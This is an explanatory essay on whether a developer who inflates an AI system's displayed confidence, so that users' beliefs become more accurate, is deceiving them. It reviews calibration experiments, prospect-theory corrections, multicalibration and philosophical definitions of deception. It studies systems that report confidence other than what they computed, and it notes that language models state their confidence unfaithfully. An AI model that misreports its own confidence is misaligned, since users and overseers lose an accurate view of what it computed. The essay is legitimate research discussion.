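# When miscalibrated AI confidence makes users' beliefs more accurate: is it deception?

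## Displayed confidence, what users believe, and what deception is

Many AI systems give a probability along with an answer. A weather model may forecast rain with 80% probability, and a chatbot will give a percentage if the user asks for one. A system's displayed confidence is the probability it gives the user that its answer is right. Engineers usually want this figure to match how often the system is right, but people often give it less weight than it deserves. Some researchers have therefore tried raising it on purpose, and *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) reports that this improved people's answers. Whether a developer who raises the figure deceives anyone depends on what deception is and which of the user's beliefs one looks at.

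Suppose an AI is right 8 times in 10 on some kind of question. Its users believe an answer is 70% likely to be right when the AI displays 80% confidence, and 80% likely when it displays 90%. The developer knows this and chooses to display 90%.

These numbers extend an illustration from *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that if people perceive a reported 90% as 80%, a system should report an actual 80% as 90%. Nobody measured those figures, but they are plausible. The paper uses a standard curve from behavioural economics that describes how people weigh probabilities, and at the paper's setting for Americans, the curve converts 0.8 and 0.9 to about 0.68 and 0.79. The match is only suggestive, because the weight people give a probability may not be quite what they believe. A change like the developer's is a compensating adjustment,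 which is a deliberate change to the displayed confidence, meant to cancel an expected error in how users interpret it.

### Calibration and the Brier score

On this system a display of 80% is calibrated and a display of 90% is not. Confidence is calibrated when it matches frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the intuitive version: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally,

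P(the answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. One wrong answer at 80% confidence is no evidence of miscalibration, but forty wrong answers in a hundred at that confidence would be strong evidence. Guo and colleagues measure miscalibration with the "expected calibration error". They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. In the example, where 80% of answers are correct, this error is 0.10 if every answer carries 90% confidence and zero if every answer carries 80%.

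Most miscalibration is accidental. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while a five-layer network of an older design was well calibrated. Language models have the same problem. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), forecasts to which a model assigned a probability of 0.93 were right only 70% of the time. A compensating adjustment, by contrast, is deliberate, because the developer already has a calibrated figure and replaces it with a miscalibrated one.

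A scoring rule measures how close the credence a user ends up with is to the truth. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The best-known rule comes from Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), a short paper on how to grade weather forecasters. In its common modern form, the Brier score is the squared distance between the credence and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

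Take the user who saw the true figure and believes 70%. When the answer is right, the score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and when it is wrong, 0.7² = 0.49. The answer is right 8 times in 10, so the expected score is

0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.17.

The user who saw the inflated figure and believes 80% scores 0.04 on a right answer and 0.64 on a wrong one, which gives

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

So the inflated display gives users more accurate beliefs on average. But on the two answers in ten that are wrong, the user who was only 70% confident was closer to the truth.

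A gain of 0.01 looks like nothing. But most of the score is beyond anyone's reach. If the AI is right with frequency p and the user's credence is b, the expected score works out to p(1 − p) + (b − p)². The first term, 0.16 here, is the price of not knowing which answers are the wrong ones, and even the best-informed user pays it as long as nothing distinguishes one answer from another. The second term is the price of being ten points off. It comes to 0.01, and the inflated display removes all of it. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, right and wrong, so it runs from 0 to 2 and would give 0.34 and 0.32.)

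Brier wanted his score to encourage honesty. He complained that existing ways of grading forecasts could lead a forecaster to predict "something other than what he thinks will occur". Under his rule, a forecaster who cannot tell one day from another does best by giving the real frequency each time. In his worked example it rains on 3 occasions out of 10. A constant forecast of 0.3 scores 0.42 on his scale, where lower is better, and a constant 0.2 scores 0.44. If we score the AI's display as a forecast, instead of scoring the user's belief, a display of 80% has an expected score of 0.16 and a display of 90% has 0.17, so the 80% display is the better forecast even though it produces the worse belief.

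### Why users believe less than the display shows

Discounting is giving a stated confidence or a piece of advice less weight than its track record warrants. Psychologists have mostly studied it with human advisers. In the usual experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees another person's estimate and may revise their own. The weight of advice is the change in the participant's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who starts at 200 km, sees an estimate of 300 km and settles on 240 km has given the advice a weight of 0.4. When the two estimates are independent and about equally accurate, averaging them, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5, tends to reduce the error. People typically give it a weight of only 0.3 to 0.4.

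People may discount advice because they know their own reasons but cannot see the adviser's. Discounting may also be a sensible habit that does badly in the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* grants that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but points out that too much trust can turn out very badly outside the laboratory. In the example, a user who reads 80% as 70% may be guarding against sources that overstate their confidence, as an AI does when it displays 90% but is right 80% of the time.

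The example assumes for simplicity that users take a flat ten points off the displayed confidence, but the right correction depends on how they discount it. A user with no opinion on a yes-or-no question starts at 50%. If seeing 80% moves them to 70%, they have gone two thirds of the way to the displayed figure. If they also went two thirds of the way to a displayed 90%, they would reach only about 77%, and the developer would have to show 95% to bring them to 80%.

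### Three things the user may believe

Vodrahalli and colleagues conceded that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user", and said they were not proposing the method for practical use. They did not specify what the user would be misled about, and there are at least three possibilities.

When an AI displays its confidence in an answer, the user may form three beliefs. The first is about how likely this particular answer is to be right. The second is about the AI's record, meaning how often it is right on cases like this one. The third is about the AI's confidence, meaning the probability of being right that the system itself computed.

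A user's confidence in a particular answer usually matches their opinion of the AI's record, so the two are easy to confuse. But a user who recognises a painting can be nearly certain that the AI has dated it correctly while thinking poorly of the AI's record on paintings. A user can also know the record from a source other than the AI's displayed confidence. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments, participants learned that the advice was about 80% accurate overall, separately from the confidence they saw on each question.

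Consider a user who has no other information, takes the display to be a sincere report of what the system computed, and thinks that AI systems are generally about ten points too sure of themselves. This is what the two displays do to the user's beliefs:

| The belief | The truth | Display reads 80% | Display reads 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely this answer is to be right | 80% | 70% | 80% |
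| How often the AI is right on such cases | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| What the AI computed | 80% | 80% | 90% |

With the true figure, the user is wrong about the answer and right about what went on inside the system. With the inflated figure it is the other way round. The display makes the belief about the answer truer *by means of* making the belief about the AI's confidence false. (This user has a further false belief that neither display cures, namely that the AI is overconfident. Its computed figure was calibrated all along.)

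Not every user reasons like this. A more suspicious user might see 90% and think that the system computed 80% and somebody inflated it. That user corrects for the inflation and gets everything in the table right. Others may see a high number and feel fairly confident without ever forming a view about what the system computed. So the bottom row of the table describes how the display affects a trusting user, and we would need data to know how many users are like that.

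For an ordinary classifier, "what the AI computed" refers to something definite, because the network outputs a number. It is less clear what the phrase refers to for a language model, because the percentage the model writes is just more generated text. Researchers nonetheless treat a model's internal confidence as something they can estimate. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* trains a probe, a small program that uses the model's internal state to estimate the probability that the model is right. The probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the probabilities the model wrote out. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) instead samples the model repeatedly to estimate how likely it is to produce conflicting answers.

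This work has introduced terms for discussing the third belief. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) defines "faithful calibration" as the match between the confidence a model expresses in words and its internal confidence, and separates this from ordinary calibration, which compares confidence with the facts. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that most earlier research compared confidence only with the facts. A model can have either kind of calibration without the other. For example, a system that computed 90%, was right 80% of the time and displayed 80% would be calibrated but not faithful. The display of 90% in the report's example is neither calibrated nor faithful.

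Current language models do not express their confidence very faithfully. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* reports that leading models score 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 means a model's wording matches its confidence perfectly and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. So a chatbot user's belief about the model's confidence may well be false even before a developer adjusts anything. The example leaves out this complication by assuming that the system computed 80% and the developer knows it.

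### Lying and deceiving

Philosophers distinguish lying from deceiving. On the traditional definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement they believe is false to someone, intending that person to believe it. The lie doesn't have to succeed. If Sophie tells Nicole that she got no homework and Nicole doesn't believe her, Sophie has still lied. The statement doesn't have to be false either. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He is convinced that the man is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner lied, but he did not deceive anyone about where the comrade was.

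The traditional definition of deception is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A looser version, from the philosopher Thomas Carson, requires only that the deceiver not believe it to be true. "Deceive" is a success verb, like "persuade", so someone who causes no false belief has at most attempted to deceive. Some philosophers drop the requirement of intention and allow that people can deceive by mistake, but nearly every version requires a false belief. People can deceive without saying anything, as in Kant's example of a man who packs a bag so that others will think he is leaving on a trip. They can also deceive by saying something true. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with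 him last night. If John concludes that she hasn't seen him, Mary has deceived him without lying.

Both definitions require someone with beliefs and intentions. In the example, the developer has them, whether or not the AI does too. Communicating through the AI doesn't change this, because people can lie through a machine and to a general audience.

On the traditional definition, the developer did not lie, because lying requires intending the hearer to believe the untruth. The developer displays 90%, believing that figure to be wrong, but intends users to believe 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a speaker tells an untruth to a hearer who distrusts him, so that the hearer will believe something the speaker thinks is true. Some philosophers call this an "altruistic lie", though it is not a lie on the traditional definition either.

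Whether the developer deceived the user depends on which row of the table we consider. The user's belief about the answer became more accurate. The belief about the AI's confidence became false, at least for the trusting user, though it is arguable whether the developer *intended* that or only foresaw it. The definitions are also written for beliefs that are true or false, and a credence of 0.7 in the answer is neither, since it can only be more or less accurate. A belief about what the system computed does fit the definitions, because the system either computed 90% or it did not.

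Insincerity is expressing a belief or degree of confidence as one's own when one does not have it. We can accuse someone of insincerity even if nobody has a false belief. A person who thinks the developer did wrong, but cannot find a user who was deceived, may be objecting to insincerity.

### The question and four answers

An AI computes an 80% probability that its answer is right, and such answers are right 80% of the time. Its developer displays 90%, knowing that users will then believe the answer is 80% likely to be right, and that they would have believed 70% if shown 80%. Does the developer deceive the users?

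One view is that the adjusted display does not deceive users, because deception requires a false belief and their belief about the AI's answer has become more accurate. An opposing view is that it does deceive them, because it gives them a false belief about how confident the AI is. A third view is that it does not deceive them because a number means what its readers take it to mean, so "90%" communicates 80% to people who read it as 80%. A fourth view is that the adjustment manipulates users or treats them paternalistically, which is objectionable whether or not it deceives them.

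## Experiments in which inflated confidence improved people's answers

The developer in the example knows exactly how users will read a number, but a real developer would have to find out. Two research groups have tried. Vodrahalli and colleagues recorded how people respond to advice, then searched for the display that would improve their answers most. Nizri and colleagues took an existing formula for how people weigh probabilities and inverted it to choose which numbers to display. Both groups displayed more extreme numbers than the calibrated ones they started from, and both reported a benefit. Neither checked whether people's beliefs became better calibrated, as the example assumes they do.

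### A model of how people take advice

The first study used four sets of 32 two-choice questions. Participants judged which of two periods a painting came from (Art), which of two American cities a photograph showed (Cities), whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic (Sarcasm), and whether a person with certain demographic characteristics earned a high income (Census). They answered by moving a pointer along a slider with one answer at each end and "uncertain" in the middle, so each response recorded both a choice and a degree of confidence. A marker on the slider then showed the AI's advice, and participants could move their pointer again. Participants did not learn during the experiment which answers were right.

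Vodrahalli and colleagues generated the marker's advice by averaging the responses of earlier participants who had worked without advice, rather than by using an AI classifier. Like a reasonable classifier's advice, it was less confident on hard questions than on easy ones. Its expected calibration error across the four tasks together was 0.074, which they call roughly calibrated.

They first showed this unaltered advice to 246 people in the United States. About half the time, people left their pointer where it was. The result was that they did better than before but worse than if they had simply followed the advice:

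| Task | People alone | The advice alone | People after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 63.7% | 90.1% | 75.5% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 77.1% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| Census | 70.1% | 78.1% | 73.6% |

The researchers then used these data to build a two-stage model of the user. The first stage predicts whether a person will respond to the advice, and the second predicts how much they will change their answer if they do. Each stage is a small neural network with twelve inputs, including the person's initial answer, the confidence of the advice, whether the two agree, and the person's age and education. For people who were not in its training data, the second network accounted for about 73% of the variation in how much they changed their answers.

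With a model of the user in hand, they could test displays on simulated people. They considered displays of the form

g(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−sign(A)(α|A| + β))).

Here A is the AI's confidence in log-odds, a scale on which 0 is a toss-up and large positive or negative numbers mean near-certainty in one answer or the other. A confidence of 80% is about 1.39. α scales the log-odds, and β adds a fixed amount to their size. With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the AI's own confidence. With α = 1 and β = 1 (values chosen for illustration), 80% becomes 92%, 55% becomes 77%, and the display never drops below 73%. The sign(A) term keeps the AI's recommended answer the same.

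To choose α and β, they minimised the expected loss

(1 − q) · L(first response) + q · L(predicted new response),

averaged over the data, where q is the predicted probability that the person responds to the advice. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the response assigns to the right answer. A person who gives the right answer 90% has a loss of 0.11, and one who gives it 10% has a loss of 2.30. The best display turned out to have a large β. The curve jumps at 50%, so that even advice close to a toss-up appears on the slider as fairly confident. Every user gets the same transformation, whatever their age or first response.

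In simulation, the new display raised final accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when the advice was 79% accurate. The gain fell to 0.7 points when the advice was 75% accurate and rose to 3.1 points when it was 85% accurate.

### What happened with real people

Vodrahalli and colleagues then recruited 50 new American participants for each task and randomly assigned them to the original display or the inflated one, about 25 people per display. They report that the inflated display improved accuracy and confidence on nearly all the tasks, with the largest improvements on Art and Cities. They repeated those two tasks with 50 British participants per task, using the display they had fitted to American data. Final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher with the inflated display on Art, 1.7 points higher on Cities, and 5.2 points higher on the two tasks combined.

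Pooling the American and British data, the difference in accuracy has a p-value of 0.009, and the difference in confidence has one of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. (The paper also contains a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is easy to mistake for the main result. It concerns the improvement people made after seeing advice of either kind.)

There is decent evidence that inflated confidence improved answers in this experiment, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The British result of 8.5 points is a difference in final accuracy between two groups of about 25 people, and some of it could easily be a difference in skill. The paper's appendix describes another experiment on Art, with 100 Americans in four groups that each had a different display. Before anyone saw advice, the groups' accuracy ranged from 63.2% to 70.3%, so chance alone had produced a gap of seven points. In that experiment, people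 with the original display improved by 10.2 points and people with the inflated display by 12.8, a difference of 2.6.

The tasks also favoured inflated confidence. In all four, the advice was on average better than the participants' own answers, so anything that made people defer more was likely to help. The paper acknowledges this, and also that it did not test experts such as doctors or how people would adapt to an inflated display over time. Its admission that the AI "can mislead the user" refers to these experiments.

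### Were the original figures too low?

The researchers told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, but it was about 90% accurate on Art and 87% on Cities, the tasks where inflation helped most. They say the gains were larger there because extra confidence helps more when the advice is better, as their simulation predicted. But the original confidence figures on these tasks may have been too low. If so, inflating them would have brought them closer to the advice's actual accuracy, and the experiment would be a case of ordinary recalibration.

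The paper's description of the advice supports this suspicion. It reports that the AI's average signed confidence was similar on all four tasks. Signed confidence uses the slider's scale, where 0 is a toss-up and 1 is certainty (so 80% becomes 0.6), and is positive when the advice is right and negative when it is wrong. The averages could not have been similar if the advice was calibrated on each task. Calibrated advice with a slider value of s is right with probability (1 + s)/2, so its signed confidence averages s². Calibrated advice with 90% accuracy must therefore average at least 0.64, while calibrated advice with 78% accuracy can average no more than 0.56.

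The confidence figures were too low on Art, too high on Sarcasm and Census, or both. The pooled calibration error of 0.074 doesn't rule out any of these possibilities, because underconfidence on one task can cancel overconfidence on another when the tasks share the same bins. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports separate errors for each task on a larger dataset from the same experimenters, including 0.084 for Art and 0.109 for Census. These values measure the size of the errors but not their direction, so they don't show which figures were too high or too low. With 32 questions per task, a single question changes the accuracy of the advice by three points.

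On Art and Cities, participants were told the advice was less accurate than it was. Apart from any problem with the displayed confidence, a developer could have fixed this by telling them the real accuracy. The cleanest tests of a compensating adjustment are therefore Sarcasm and Census, where the advice was 78% accurate and participants had been told 80%. The gains on those two tasks were smaller, and the British replication left both out.

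### Two ways for an inflated number to help

In the running example, inflation works because users subtract ten points from every figure. Vodrahalli and colleagues also describe a different mechanism, using a simplified user who either keeps their first response or adopts the advice exactly. This user switches only if the confidence stated with the advice exceeds their own by some margin, say ten points.

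Suppose such a user is 75% sure of answer B. The AI gives answer A a probability of 80%, and answers like this are right 80% of the time. If the developer displays 80%, the user ignores it because it doesn't meet the required margin. If the developer displays 86%, the user adopts it, and their credence in A rises from 25% to 86%. Their expected Brier score improves from 0.46 to 0.16 because the inflated number gets them to change their mind, but the six points of inflation also leave them six points too confident.

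Which of these mechanisms was at work matters a lot for the claim that the false number produces a true belief. One display in the appendix experiment ignored the AI's confidence and put the marker 95% of the way to the recommended end of the slider on every question. After adjustment for people's first responses, accuracy rose by 29.1 points with this display, 28.5 with the one tuned to the user, and 19.0 with the original figures. Part of the benefit therefore seems to have come from pushing people harder towards advice that was usually right, and an instruction to follow it might have helped just as much.

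(The fitted display did get more people to respond to the advice than the constant one did, and the paper prefers it for this reason.)

### A correction from prospect theory

Nizri and colleagues didn't need to collect data on their users first. They used prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options, in which people act as if high probabilities were lower than they are and low probabilities higher. The standard curve for this is

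w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

The further γ drops below 1, the more people distort probabilities; at γ = 1 they would weigh them correctly. The study used γ = 0.71, an earlier international survey's estimate for Americans.

For p = 0.8, the numerator is 0.8^0.71 = 0.853. The sum in the denominator is 0.853 + 0.319 = 1.172, which becomes 1.251 when raised to the power 1/0.71. So w(0.8) = 0.853/1.251 = 0.68, the figure given earlier. Since w(p) = 0.8 when p is about 0.91, by this formula a system that computes 80% should display 91% to get people to act as if the display were 80%.

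The inverse has no simple formula, so the study used an approximation, with 1/γ in place of the three exponents γ and the outer exponent left alone:

w⁻¹(p) ≈ p^(1/γ) / (p^(1/γ) + (1 − p)^(1/γ))^(1/γ).

The paper reports that the formula's average error is less than one percentage point, but the error is larger for high probabilities. The formula converts 80% to 94%, which the original curve maps to about 85% rather than back to 80%. As printed, the formula returns slightly more than 100% for probabilities above about 91%. Participants may therefore have seen numbers a few points higher than the theory requires.

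The correction lowers probabilities below about 39%, because people overweight them. For example, a forecast would show a 10% chance of rain as about 4.5%. Overall, the correction pushes displayed probabilities towards 0% and 100%.

The study tested this on two tasks. In the first, 150 people imagined they were planning an outdoor activity, saw a probability of rain, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel. In the second, 175 people acted as loan officers. They read about a borrower, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, saw the predicted probability of repayment, and could revise their rating. They earned a small bonus for approving loans that borrowers repaid and refusing those that borrowers didn't. Everyone worked through 20 cases, saw the outcome of each, and rated how much they trusted the system.

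Each person saw one of five kinds of number:

- the raw output of a neural network
- the same output after calibration
- the calibrated output with the prospect-theory correction
- the raw output with the correction
- the corrected, calibrated numbers paired with random outcomes, as a control.

The researchers correlated each person's ratings with the predictions and averaged the correlations. People's actions followed the corrected, calibrated numbers more closely than any of the others, and the difference was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with the corrected raw output in the loan task. Calibration alone barely made people's actions follow the predictions more closely, even though on the rain data it cut the network's expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008. People trusted the random control least, and their trust in the other four sets of predictions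 did not differ significantly.

A higher correlation isn't necessarily an improvement. If the correction made everyone far too ready to cancel their picnics, but equally so on wet and dry days, the correlation wouldn't change. Spreading the numbers towards 0 and 100 also gives people bigger differences to react to, which could raise the correlation even if nobody weighs any number more correctly. The random control shows that people follow spread-out numbers less closely when the numbers predict nothing. It can't show how much of the gain came from the spreading, because both displays in that comparison were spread out. The loan officers' bonuses would have been a better measure of how well they decided, but the paper gives only one average for all of them, 31 cents.

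### What people ended up believing

Neither study reports how well calibrated people's final beliefs were. Vodrahalli and colleagues report accuracy, how often people responded to the advice, and confidence in the correct answer, counted as negative when the person chose the wrong one. On the British sample, this signed confidence rose by 0.149 with the inflated display. Overconfidence also raises this measure, so the increase doesn't by itself show that people's beliefs improved. Someone who is right 80% of the time scores, on average, 0.6 times their position on the slider, which gives 0.36 if they are 80% confident and 0.60 if they are certain of everything. But that certainty makes their Brier score worse, moving it from 0.16 to 0.20.

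In the appendix experiment on Art, people who saw the inflated display were right 82.7% of the time, and their signed confidence averaged 0.57. If we treat the slider as a measure of belief, they were overconfident overall if their average confidence in their wrong answers was above about 62%, and underconfident if it was below. Either is plausible, so the published averages don't show which they were.

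The slider is a somewhat doubtful measure of belief. Participants' pay rose in proportion to their confidence when they were right and fell in proportion when they were wrong. Under this rule, unlike the Brier rule, someone who leans even slightly towards one answer maximises their expected pay by moving the slider all the way to that end. The formula in the appendix also calculates the bonus from the first response only, so participants may have had no financial reason to think carefully about the second.

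The researchers designed the display to make people's beliefs accurate. Cross-entropy, like the Brier score, is lowest when people's confidence matches the real frequency. If the model of the user was right, the display that minimised cross-entropy should have left people with more accurate beliefs on average. But the paper doesn't report the cross-entropy or the Brier score of the real participants' final responses, though the researchers could have computed either from the data.

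In the other study, Nizri and colleagues asked people how likely they were to cancel a trip, but not how likely they thought it was to rain. People may believe that rain is 80% likely and still act as if it were 68% likely, so inflating the forecast to correct their actions could leave them believing that rain is more likely than it is.

The two studies also don't report what participants thought the system had computed, which is the belief that matters most to anyone who calls the display deceptive. Nor do they report how participants would have reacted on learning that somebody had changed the number. We therefore don't know how many participants resembled the trusting user in the example.

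### When calibrated confidence isn't enough

The two studies treat calibrated confidence as correct information that people misread. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that it can fail even people who read it correctly, because a user often knows things the AI doesn't, and calibration is an average over all users, whatever they know.

They call a decision-maker rational if more confidence never makes them less willing to act. If a rational doctor would treat a patient when she and the AI are both 70% confident that treatment will help, she would also treat when both are 80% confident. They prove that in some situations no rational policy is the best one, even though the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence is a sensible guide.

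Their proof contains a small example, which is easier to follow with numbers filled in. A doctor has low, medium or high confidence that a treatment will help. The AI displays 50%, 60% or 90%. Six combinations occur, all equally often, and the cells give the real chance that the treatment helps:

| Doctor's own confidence | AI displays 50% | AI displays 60% | AI displays 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | never occurs | never occurs |
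| Medium | 30% | 90% | never occurs |
| High | 90% | 30% | 90% |

Each column averages to the number at its top, so the AI is perfectly calibrated. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since the treatment helps 30%, 60% and 70% of the time as her confidence rises from low to high. But in the middle column, where the AI displays 60%, she should treat if her own confidence is medium and refuse if it is high. No sensible person would come up with this rule. If wrongly treating and wrongly refusing are equally bad, the best policy leads to the right decision 80% of the time, compared with 73% for the best policy that a rational doctor could follow.

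The proof's examples are contrived, as the paper admits, but it takes only one column like the middle one to cause the trouble.

The paper cites the finding of Vodrahalli and colleagues as a puzzle that nobody had a theory for, but the theorem doesn't justify inflating confidence. If the developer displays 75% wherever the AI computed 60%, the doctors with high and medium confidence still see the same number as each other, and it still lies between the other two numbers. Any display that keeps the AI's figures in the same order, as g does, leaves the rational doctor with the same policies to choose from. Inflation might help her choose a better one of these, but it can't add the policy that the theorem shows is unavailable to her.

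Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez instead propose aligning the AI's confidence with the user's. The two are aligned if the real chance of a good outcome never falls when both confidences rise. They prove that a rational user can then do as well as possible, and that if the alignment is slightly off, the loss is at most proportional to the misalignment. One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the user's own confidence. The doctor first reports how confident she is. Where the system would have displayed 60%, it now displays 90% if her confidence is medium and 30% if it is high. She can be right 80% of the time by following the display.

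Like the developer's 90%, these figures differ from what the system would otherwise have shown and depend on facts about the user. But they are calibrated, since the treatment helps in 90% of the cases marked 90%. The adjustment uses the doctor's confidence as additional evidence about the patient. The developer in the running example has no additional evidence about the answer, only a prediction about how the user will react.

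The same paper reexamined data from the four tasks in the earlier experiments to see whether alignment matters in practice. Alignment was closest on Cities, the only task on which people with advice outperformed the AI alone. A comparison of four tasks that differ in many ways is weak evidence, and the paper presents its conclusions as tentative, pending an experiment that varies alignment within a single task.

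*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment in which 703 participants played an online card game. In each round, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and bet on whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. The player then saw the AI's probability of red, calibrated by design, and could change the bet. Three groups of about 100 people had the same AI but saw differently biased samples of the cards, which changed how well their own confidence aligned with the AI's. Players whose first bet was wrong, given the actual pile, corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned groups. The AI's calibration can't explain this, because its measured calibration error was lowest in the group with the worst alignment.

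That large difference came from changing what the players knew. A developer controls only the display, so the relevant comparison is between the worst-aligned group and a fourth group, which saw the same biased cards but had an AI that the researchers had realigned by multicalibration. The fourth group made the best bet about 2 percentage points more often than the worst-aligned group. The evidence for this was strong among players whose first bet was already the best one and weak among the others. The researchers got this small gain without making the AI any less calibrated.

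Alignment should also make it easier for users to learn when to rely on the AI, according to *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026). Without alignment, a user has to learn what to do for every combination of their own confidence and the AI's. If the user has four levels of confidence and the AI has ten, there are 40 combinations. With perfect alignment, the user needs to learn only four cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence, and go with the AI when its confidence is above the cut-off. The paper compares the two cases using "regret", the total amount a learner loses over T decisions relative to someone who knew the best policy from the start. In the worst case, regret grows at least as fast as √(40T) without alignment, and no faster than √(4T log T) with it.

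The paper tested this by running learning algorithms on the data from the card game and the four advice tasks. Algorithms that assumed the simpler structure learned faster on every dataset except Census, even though the alignment was never perfect. The test involved no new human participants, so we don't know whether people would learn the same way.

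## The view that there is no deception without a false belief

The inflated confidence display makes users' beliefs about the answer more accurate, so on this view the developer has done the opposite of deceiving them, even though the displayed number was false. Most of the arguments for this view come from philosophers writing about lies between people, and they are stronger when belief is treated as a matter of degree.

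### Definitions that require a false belief

Augustine's *On Lying*, written more than 1,500 years ago, describes a case with much the same structure. A man knows that there are robbers on a certain road. Someone he wants to keep safe is about to take it, but the man knows that this traveller never believes him. So he says that the road has no robbers, and the traveller assumes he is lying and stays away. Augustine describes him as saying something false so as *not* to deceive. Whether the man lied depends on whether a lie is any deliberate falsehood or only one that aims to deceive. The developer also corrects for distrust, but the user only takes off ten points, while the traveller believes the opposite of what he hears.

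Most modern definitions of deception still require a false belief but differ on the other conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several refinements. Carson also counts it as deception to make someone keep a false belief that they would otherwise have given up. The philosopher James Mahon adds that the deceiver must cause the false belief by supplying evidence. On his view, Andrew deceives Ben about vampires if he convinces him with a book that purports to prove they exist, but not if he makes Ben believe in them by operating on his brain. A displayed percentage is evidence, so the developer meets Mahon's condition, but this evidence doesn't produce a false belief about the answer.

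Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed a much wider definition in 1977. They thought people could deceive someone without giving them a false belief, by making them lose a true belief or keeping them from gaining one. On their account, I deceive you if I hide part of the newspaper so that you won't learn about a distant earthquake. They also included deception by omission, as when parents don't correct a child's belief in Santa Claus. This makes eight kinds of deception, because the deceiver can either cause or allow each of four effects (gaining a false belief, keeping one, losing a true belief, failing to gain one).

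One might expect such a broad definition to count against the developer. On the user's belief about the answer, it counts against the honest display instead. A developer who displays 80%, knowing that users will take it as 70%, lets them go on without a true belief about how likely the answer is to be right. That is deception by omission on Chisholm and Feehan's scheme, and the display of 90% is the way to avoid it. (The inflated display does cost a trusting user a true belief about what the system computed, which is the basis of the opposing view.)

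Many philosophers think that Chisholm and Feehan define deception too broadly, and that it requires a false belief. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing that it is Riga, and someone who keeps you from finding out leaves you ignorant without deceiving you. If these philosophers are right, the honest display isn't deceptive either. But their narrower definition still gives no reason to say that the developer who displays 90% deceives users about the answer.

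### A formal definition and the wrong answers

The argument so far has ignored the answers that turn out to be wrong. They cause trouble in a formal definition for AI agents by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*. It takes over Carson's requirement of a false belief and translates it into behaviour, to avoid having to decide whether AI systems have minds. An agent believes something if it acts as though it knows it is true and would have acted differently had it known it was false. An agent intends an effect if the effect is its reason for acting, so that it would have done something else if the effect had already been secured. A sender deceives a target about a proposition if

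1. the sender intends to bring about the target's decision,
2. the target believes the proposition, and it is false, and
3. the sender does not believe it.

In the main example, a signaller is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise. It always defends its position, so a rival who would attack only a weak signaller never attacks. When the signaller is weak, the rival acts as though the signaller were strong, and the signaller has deceived the rival.

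Suppose an AI's user must either use or discard an answer, and that displaying 90% leads them to use it. When the answer is wrong, the user acts as though it were right, and so has a false belief. The developer doesn't share that belief, because a developer who knew the answer was right would presumably display 100%. The developer also intends to influence the user's decision, having displayed 90% instead of 80% only because users would respond too weakly to 80%. All three conditions hold, so the developer deceives every user who relies on a wrong answer.

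That would be a serious problem for anyone defending the display, but the definition also counts plainly honest people as deceivers. Suppose a surgeon truthfully tells a patient that an operation has an 80% chance of success, hoping that the patient will agree to it. If the operation fails, the surgeon also meets all three conditions, because the definition treats a patient who acts on an 80% chance as believing that the operation will succeed. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure of belief might allow deception to be measured more precisely, and this dispute needs such a measure because it is about percentages.

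### Krauss's worse-off requirement

People can also deceive by changing how confident someone is. In an example from Fallis and Lewis's *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (2019), a big bet at poker may not convince an opponent that you have a strong hand, but it may create enough doubt that he folds. To apply this to the developer, we need a way to tell whether a change in confidence leaves someone better or worse informed.

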